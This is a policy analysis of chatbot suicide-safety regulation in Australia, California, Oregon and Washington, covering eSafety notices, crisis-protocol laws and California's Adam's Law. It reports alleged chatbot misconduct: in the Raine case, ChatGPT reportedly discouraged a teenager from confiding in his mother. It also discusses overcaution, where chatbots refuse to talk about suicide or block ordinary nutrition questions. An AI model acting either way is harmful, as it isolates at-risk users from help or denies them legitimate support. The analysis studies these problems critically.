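eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists three breaches of the new codes up to 6 November 2026. It withholds the names of all three services, and no entry names any of the four companion companies.

In the first case, eSafety contacted an Argentina-based service that generates fake nude images of real people, and got no reply (eSafety, 2026). In May it gave the company 14 days to stop children from using the service. If the company failed to comply, eSafety could seek a court penalty or order search engines to stop listing the site.

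A June case also concerned missing age checks on an AI service. In November eSafety found that a service covered by the code for messaging and similar products had not carried out its risk assessments. None of the published descriptions mentions a chatbot's response to a suicidal user.

Parliament passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the Act requires online services, including AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable risks before harm occurs. The maximum penalty is 5% of a company's global revenue.

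The new law also addresses emotional dependence on chatbots, a danger that the codes largely miss. The notices defined self-harm material as content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. A chatbot could make a lonely teenager dependent on it without producing any such content. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* describes an amendment that requires services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. This requirement could affect a product's basic design, including whether a companion tells users it will always be there.

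### What compelled answers can and can't establish

The main strength of the notices is that companies had to answer questions they would probably have avoided. Nomi and Chub AI, for example, admitted that they had no safety staff. They had little reason to invent this, so the admission is more convincing than a claim that a safeguard exists. Every company answered similar questions about the same three months, so readers can also compare their answers, which is much harder with the safety pages that companies write for themselves.

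But eSafety didn't test the products or verify the answers. Character.AI's statement that it had classifiers on every model is evidence that the classifiers existed, though they could still have missed many suicidal messages.

Percentages of models can also be misleading, because each model counts equally even if nearly everyone talks to just one. Nomi's figures are all close to multiples of one-sixth, so it probably used six models. It didn't check users' messages for self-harm on its own proprietary model, which could matter more than all the others combined.

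The summary also gives conflicting figures for Nomi. The share of its models with no check for self-harm in their output is 17% in one passage and 83% in the description of the accompanying chart. If Nomi did have six models, either one or five had no check. The figures for pornography conflict in the same way, so someone may have confused the models that had checks with those that didn't.

The information was about six months old when it was published, and two of the products had changed substantially by then. Reports under the codes won't provide updates quickly, because no company has to submit its first before March 2027 and eSafety can't demand more than one a year. eSafety can still send further notices under the Expectations, including ones that require repeated reports.

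Inman Grant seems to recognise the main weakness. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that she argued in November 2026 that companies' policies and assurances can't show whether safeguards work. She wants regulators to have the skills and powers to examine the systems themselves.

Notices would be most useful for guiding such testing. Once Nomi had admitted which models lacked checks, a tester could have run the same simulated crisis conversations on models with and without them. If the results were similar, the checks were probably doing little. The regulator could also have asked all four companies to run the same set of messages through their detectors and report how many were flagged, giving comparable sensitivity figures.

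### Objections and the regulator's replies

Technology industry associations drafted the codes. AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids* quotes the director of one, DIGI, as saying the codes would strengthen protections for families "without losing the benefits of digital services". Many participants in a Senate inquiry were less convinced, according to Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, and the inquiry then considered alternatives such as a duty of care.

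eSafety replies that the codes represent what the industry itself considers proportionate and feasible. That makes it harder for a company to argue later that it can't comply. It may also explain why the code lets a high-risk service rely on age checks, which leave the product unchanged for adults.

**Privacy and adults' access.** An age check may require an identity document or a face scan. eSafety says that checks must comply with privacy law, that the service manages them rather than the government, and that adults keep access to legal material. Companies must also consider whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the gain in safety.

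These replies deal with misuse of the data, but even a lawful check can put people off. Someone who wants to talk about suicide anonymously may leave when an app asks for a passport. The code lets a company check age only when a user tries to generate restricted material, which would spare most people the check. But a suicidal user could then face the request at the worst moment. A company could avoid this by always keeping supportive conversation available without an age check.

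The US ambassador and Australia's opposition warned that the new duty of care would lead companies to censor lawful speech. iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reports the regulator's answer that internet companies make their money from engagement. That gives them a reason not to delete popular content, but a chatbot's operator has less reason to allow a conversation about suicide, which brings legal risk and very little revenue.

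**Loss of useful support.** Among children who had used an AI assistant or companion, eSafety's survey found that 20% had asked for advice about their mental health or wellbeing, about 85% said the AI had at some point made them feel something positive, and 47% said it had made them feel something negative. On her page *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026), Kate Chaney, the independent MP who proposed the amendment on emotional dependence, describes a young user who knows her chatbot isn't human but values the emotional understanding it seems to offer.

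Inman Grant says companions are neither designed for children nor experts in mental health. In Cyber Daily's *AI giants face fines of $49.5m if tech isn't child-safe* (2026), she adds that "they're always affirming, and they don't question". She is right about the danger, but a child who loses access to a companion may not turn to a counsellor instead. Nobody has reported what under-18s did after they lost open-ended chat on Character.AI.

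A chatbot can ask a teenager about suicidal thoughts and encourage them to tell someone without generating self-harm material as the notices define it. A cautious company may block the whole subject anyway, because the code penalises harmful output but not needless refusals. The regulator could discourage this by asking companies in its next notices how often their chatbots refuse to talk to someone who has asked for help.

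## California, Oregon and Washington: crisis protocols required by law

Laws in California, Oregon and Washington require a chatbot to offer help when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, which Australia's codes don't. California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026, and Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027. Each requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a written procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide or self-harm, called a crisis protocol, and to publish its details. In September 2026 California added SB 1119, a much longer law to protect children, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

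### Which chatbots the laws cover

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship across several interactions and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Washington's definition is similar but leaves out social needs. Because both definitions depend on what a chatbot can do, a company can't avoid either law by calling its product a general assistant. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for much more than that. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

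The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) uses a narrower definition. It covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An operator might try to avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions. That could make the chatbot less clingy, but it would also stop the chatbot from checking on a user who had been suicidal the night before.

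| | California, SB 243 | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to detect | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Ideation or intent, for suicide or self-harm | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders |
| Standard for detection | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring ideation | Evidence-based methods | "Reasonable methods" |
| First response | A notification referring the user to crisis services | A referral to 988 with contact details and a link, or to a youth line for under-25s | An automated or human response referring the user to crisis resources |
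| If the user still expresses risk | Nothing specified | "Additional intervention" | Nothing specified |
| Published | The protocol, and yearly referral counts through a state office from July 2027 | The protocol and a yearly referral count | The protocol and the previous year's referral count |
| Who may sue | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Anyone injured by a violation, for the same amounts | The attorney general, and individuals under the state's Consumer Protection Act |

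Two comparisons by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, contain mistakes about Washington. *The Rest of the West* wrongly states in its key points that Washington provides fixed statutory damages, as California and Oregon do. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* treats Washington as having no reporting duty comparable to those in the other two states, although Washington's law also requires operators to publish referral counts.

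### California's "evidence-based methods"

SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't specify a method or a minimum accuracy. The Columbia scale is backed by research, but a chatbot is only using it if it asks the scale's questions. For a classifier, the obvious evidence would be its sensitivity and specificity against clinicians' ratings. An operator would struggle to defend a list of keywords, like the one Character.AI used to trigger referrals, without showing how many indirect statements it misses. The word "measuring" also suggests a graded result rather than a yes or no.

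The requirement appears in the section on annual reports, and those reports don't have to include measurements of ideation. An operator could therefore argue that the requirement applies only to its record-keeping. Oregon's wording avoids this problem by requiring evidence-based methods for detecting risk in what users write.

Another phrase in SB 243 could make chatbots worse. Operators must report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, this wording favours chatbots that display a phone number and refuse to discuss suicide, although clinicians recommend asking about it directly. The legislature probably meant responses that promote suicide, but a cautious company may follow the literal wording. Oregon's law is clearer because it targets content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Washington's also covers descriptions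 of how to self-harm, but neither law gives operators a reason to stop their chatbots from asking whether someone is safe.

### Oregon's "additional intervention"

Of the three states' laws, only Oregon's covers what happens after the first referral. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts or intent, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices and expertise. This requirement addresses a failure alleged in the Raine case, that ChatGPT kept mentioning help but otherwise barely changed its replies.

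To comply, an operator has to track whether the chatbot has already made a referral and whether the risk has continued, which a filter that reads one message at a time can't do. Showing the same banner again would be a weak response because the person has already seen it. The chatbot could instead ask whether the user has a plan to hurt themselves, help them write a safety plan or offer a one-tap call. The law doesn't specify how long the operator must keep track, so it is unclear whether someone who returns the next day is "continuing" to express risk.

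The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether operators themselves might have to intervene more actively. It cites an unsuccessful Virginia bill that would have required reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases. Oregon's law is unlikely to impose such a duty, because it requires the chatbot to provide the intervention. An operator worried about a lawsuit might still call the police as a precaution, which could make other users afraid to speak up. The state could prevent this by publishing examples of acceptable interventions.

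Lines for Life, the charity that championed Oregon's law, overstates what the law guarantees. The headline of its *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* describes a connection to human care, but an operator can satisfy the first step with a link and contact details. The charity also has an interest in the law because it runs YouthLine, the kind of service chatbots may refer users under 25 to. Allowing such referrals is still sensible, since a teenager may find it easier to talk to a trained peer than to an adult stranger.

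### Washington's "reasonable methods" and eating disorders

Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires "reasonable methods" for identifying suicidal ideation or self-harm. This standard lets an operator adopt a better technique before researchers have published much about it, but it also gives the operator more room to defend a poor one. It should become more demanding as testing gets cheaper. VERA-MH's developers estimated that a simulated test of one model costs about $220, and at that price an operator would find it hard to justify never having run one.

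Operators must also identify expressions of eating disorders, which a classifier trained only on suicide would miss. A request for a low-calorie recipe is usually harmless, but may not be if the user has described fainting and hiding meals. The Future of Privacy Forum worries that operators will respond by blocking ordinary questions about nutrition. Operators could avoid much of this by having the chatbot ask a clarifying question before it restricts anything.

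The law is unclear about how operators should respond to eating disorders. It defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, which doesn't obviously describe an eating disorder, and requires referrals to appropriate crisis resources "including a suicide hotline or crisis text line". Someone who is starving themselves but isn't suicidal may find a referral to a suicide hotline confusing, so an operator could also show a specialist eating disorder service.

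Washington has additional rules for operators who aim a chatbot at minors or know that a user is a minor. These operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults. According to the Raines, ChatGPT did this when it discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother, a reply that a crisis banner would not have corrected.

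### What a referral count leaves out

All three states will make operators publish how often their chatbots refer users to crisis services. Suppose two services each report 10,000 correct referrals in a year, each to a different person:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals reported | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Users at risk | 12,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of them reached | 83% | 10% |
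| Users at risk who got no referral | 2,000 | 90,000 |

The published figure would be identical for both services, although B missed 45 times as many people. To tell them apart, a reader needs the number of users at risk:

*share reached = people correctly referred ÷ people at risk*

A detector doesn't count the people it misses, so the operator would need an audit of randomly chosen conversations to estimate that number.

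Real counts will be harder to interpret than the ones in the table. The laws require operators to report the number of referrals, so one person who sees a banner 20 times may add 20 to the total. Operators also don't have to separate correct referrals from false alarms. If service B lowered its threshold and sent another 90,000 referrals to people who weren't at risk, its total would rise tenfold, but the service wouldn't reach anyone else who needed help. A count could also fall because a chatbot got better at helping people before they reached a crisis.

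California's law makes the problem worse because an operator's report to the state "shall include only" its referral count and protocols. A company willing to disclose its detector's sensitivity would have to publish it elsewhere. The first reports will also be out of date. Operators in California start reporting in July 2027 on the previous calendar year. Oregon's first reports are due by the end of 2027 and also cover the previous year, when the law wasn't yet in force, so Oregonians may not see a count of referrals made under the law until December 2028.

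According to the *SB 1546 Staff Measure Summary* (Hart, 2026), Oregon's original bill would have required operators to report to the state's health authority. The enacted law requires them only to post their reports on a public web page, so no agency is responsible for collecting the reports or questioning an implausible figure.

A published protocol is more useful than a count because outsiders can test it. If an operator states that its chatbot asks a direct question after any indirect hint of suicide, a researcher can type some hints and see whether it does. But none of the laws requires operators to publish a detector's thresholds or error rates, so readers won't know how often the protocol fails.

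### What Adam's Law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), phases in its duties:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect, including its requirement to check ages |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, child safety policies, crisis protocols, time limits and parental controls |
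| 1 January 2028 | The attorney general's public channel for complaints about chatbots must be open |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audits of chatbots already on the market |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption ends for operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue |

The law removes SB 243's rules for minors, including reminders every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material. The removal has no delayed start date, but the replacement rules begin in July. California therefore appears to have neither set of rules for six months, although SB 243's crisis protocol for all users stays in force.

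**Age checks.** An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Apps will receive an age range from the phone's operating system or app store. Eichen and Leong expect the state's forthcoming social media regulations to set the standard for people who use a web browser. The proposed regulations would allow methods such as facial age estimation and identity documents but would not accept a user's own statement of age.

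An adults-only service avoids most of the duties in California's Adam's Law, but it must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, was therefore only partly right to report that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18.

**Safety plans.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows children to use it must assess the foreseeable harms to them and take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds. Of all the laws' requirements, this assessment comes closest to safety by design. The operator must also summarise its test results and describe its methods. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running other tests, which is a useful safeguard against training a model to pass a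 published test. It must also publish a child safety policy explaining how the chatbot is designed to prevent harm.

By default, a child can use a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these limits. The daily limit would have cut Adam's alleged average of 3.7 hours a day by nearly half. But it applies separately to each operator, so a child can switch to another company's chatbot when the time runs out.

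The law's time limits have no exception for a child in crisis. If a girl tells a chatbot in the 59th minute that she wants to die, the operator has to decide whether to break the limit or end the conversation. Operators would do better to settle this before launch, for instance by keeping access to a crisis line open after ordinary chat stops.

Memory of earlier conversations is also off by default, but an operator may use information necessary to keep the child safe. That exception should allow something like OpenAI's safety summaries.

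Operators must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about a safety concern, flattering the child excessively, or encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. The chatbot also must not try to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless it is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Few if any chatbots currently qualify for this exception, so a cautious operator might withhold even a breathing exercise in case it counts as treatment.

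### Audits and liability

Each audited operator hires an outside auditor to check whether the operator has followed policies that comply with the law. The auditor must also describe the tests the operator ran on its safeguards. Later audits follow every two years, or sooner if a substantial change increases the risk to children. The law contains two versions of the audit section, both with the same schedule and revenue threshold, and another bill, AB 1405, determines which applies.

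The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general receives a fuller summary and can request the whole report for cause, but must keep it confidential. Outside researchers may therefore learn that an auditor found the crisis protocol satisfactory, but not how many emergencies the detector missed. The revenue exemption also spares small companies the cost of an audit until 2032. A company with seven employees, like Nomi, may be least able to afford one, but it may also have nobody working full-time on safety.

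Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for that child, can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, protective features, default settings, notices about AI or control of harmful replies. Emotional distress counts as harm only if it is serious. The law doesn't let a family sue merely because a company skipped its risk assessment or audit. Lawsuits like the Raines' can still proceed, because the new duties add to existing law.

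### Alerts to parents and teenagers who fear them

Adam's Law doesn't always require an operator to alert a parent when a teenager is in danger. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent as soon as practicable, if the accounts are linked and the alert doesn't risk serious harm to the child
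- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent crisis line

An operator can therefore comply by providing a call button, without ever contacting a parent. If it does send a parent an alert, it must tell the child. It must also warn children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may be notified.

The duty to notify a parent is stronger after harm has occurred. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. An operator must also keep them if it sends an alert, but not if it provides only a crisis-line button. This gives operators a reason to prefer the button, because they would have fewer records to keep and courts would have fewer to demand. The state could fix this by requiring the same records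 for both options.

These duties also depend on the operator determining that a threat exists. A poor detector will trigger few of them, as the missing alerts in the ChatGPT for Teens tests suggest.

Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes an earlier, broader draft from June that would have required operators to alert parents with linked accounts within 12 hours if the child faced a substantial risk of various harms, including harms unrelated to suicide. The narrower rule that replaced it should cause fewer false alarms, but a parent might learn nothing during the weeks when a teenager is getting worse.

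Some teenagers have good reason to fear an alert to their parents. A boy who is suicidal because his parents have rejected his sexuality could be in more danger after they receive one. The law allows the operator to withhold the alert in such a case, but the operator has to recognise the danger from what the boy has typed. Other teenagers would be ashamed or expect to lose their phone. They may refuse to link accounts, choose milder words or use an app that doesn't check ages.

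A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a chatbot alone helps 10 of every 100 teenagers who disclose an imminent danger, and that adding an alert to a parent raises this to 15. If a share *s* of teenagers stop disclosing because they know about the alerts, and get no help, the alerts do more good overall only if:

*15 × (1 − s) > 10, so s < 1/3*

These figures are invented, but an alert can get help to some teenagers while deterring others from disclosing. An alert that made teenagers who disclose 50% more likely to be helped would still do harm overall if it led more than a third of them to stop disclosing. None of the four laws requires operators to measure how many teenagers stop disclosing.

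The better design would let a teenager choose a trusted adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and alert a parent only when nobody suitable is available. Adam's Law doesn't forbid this, but the operator would still need to provide the crisis-line option to satisfy its duty.

### OpenAI's support and its critics

OpenAI, which Adam's parents are suing, supported the law named after him. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (August 2026), O'Leary praised its age checks, audits, parental tools and crisis support. She argued that teenagers should keep access to AI for learning, with stronger protections on by default. She also defended ChatGPT's memory, which can help it recognise a worrying pattern as well as continue a school project.

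Forlini reports that a year earlier, OpenAI had favoured efforts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. What it had already built helps explain the change. ChatGPT had parental controls and a system for estimating age, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, ten days before its *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) urged Newsom to sign. Rules that match a company's existing product cost it less than they cost a competitor. The bill also built on a framework that OpenAI and the child advocacy group Common Sense Media had proposed as a ballot measure and then withdrawn. OpenAI's advantage doesn't make the protections bad, but its support doesn't show that they are strong enough.

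The bill became weaker in the days before OpenAI endorsed it. The digests of successive drafts collected by CalMatters (2026) include a general duty to ensure that a chatbot doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk" to minors, and punitive damages for families. The enacted law includes neither. The digests and the amendment dates in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) indicate that legislators added the general duty on 17 August and removed both provisions on 28 August, the date on OpenAI's letter to Newsom.

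Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that Altman had tried to speak with the governor about the legislation that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part in the negotiations, so the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI secured the changes.

Industry and advocacy groups both criticised the earlier drafts. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators removed rules it considered too prescriptive and burdensome, although the Chamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction". The American Innovators Network warned of disproportionate costs for start-ups, and the final law's audit exemption partly addresses that objection. The Children's Advocacy Institute, Parent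 Collective and Oakland Privacy wanted a stronger bill. They had more reason to be disappointed by the final version, which replaced annual audits with audits every two years and dropped a plan to let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data.

Even so, in a statement published by Senator Steve Padilla's office, Adam's parents thanked the legislature for passing "critically important" safety legislation.

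### A general duty of care or specific rules

The duty that legislators removed would have let a court consider whether a chatbot was unreasonably dangerous even if its operator had followed every listed rule. In the Raine case, OpenAI counted 100 or more referrals in Adam's conversations, which might have satisfied a law that required only referrals, whatever else ChatGPT told him. Legislators can't list every harmful reply in advance, especially when each new model may fail differently. A company that knows it will have to defend its whole design has a reason to look for hazards that nobody has listed.

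The case for specific rules is that companies and families can tell what they require. A parent can check whether a chatbot stops after an hour, and a prosecutor can prove that an operator published no protocol. Under a general duty, companies may wait years for a court to decide what was reasonable, after someone has been hurt. Fear of liability could also lead some companies to stop their chatbots from discussing suicide at all. Small companies would have the most difficulty coping with the uncertainty.

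In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and certain other harmful behaviour. Since no developer can rule out every bad reply, that standard could have come close to banning companion chatbots for minors. An "unreasonable risk" standard is more workable because a court can consider how likely a failure was and what the company did to prevent it.

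Adam's Law includes a limited general duty, since operators must reasonably reduce the risks they identify. But a company that searches carelessly will identify fewer risks and so have fewer to reduce. The strongest law would set specific rules as a minimum and add a general duty to cover dangers those rules miss. It should also make clear that keeping a suicidal user talking and asking direct questions isn't evidence of negligence. Negligence law already provides something like a general duty, which the Raines are relying on, but a statute could settle in advance that the duty covers chatbots.

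### Federal law

Congress could override the state laws through pre-emption, the rule that federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict or where Congress reserves a subject for itself. In spring 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum listed several federal chatbot proposals, including the GUARD Act, the CHAT Act and the SAFE Bots Act. At the end of August, O'Leary still cited "the absence of federal action" as a reason for California to set a standard. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI was also asking Congress for mandatory national rules on advanced AI.

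The effect on suicidal users would depend on how Congress wrote such a law. A national minimum would extend basic protections to states that have none and let Oregon keep its duty of further intervention. A single national standard could remove that duty and California's time limits, even if it required only a hotline number.

The state laws could also face First Amendment challenges on free speech grounds. The California and Washington laws each have a severability clause, which is meant to preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. Oregon's law has no such clause, so a successful challenge to its vague phrase "additional intervention" could put more of the law at risk.
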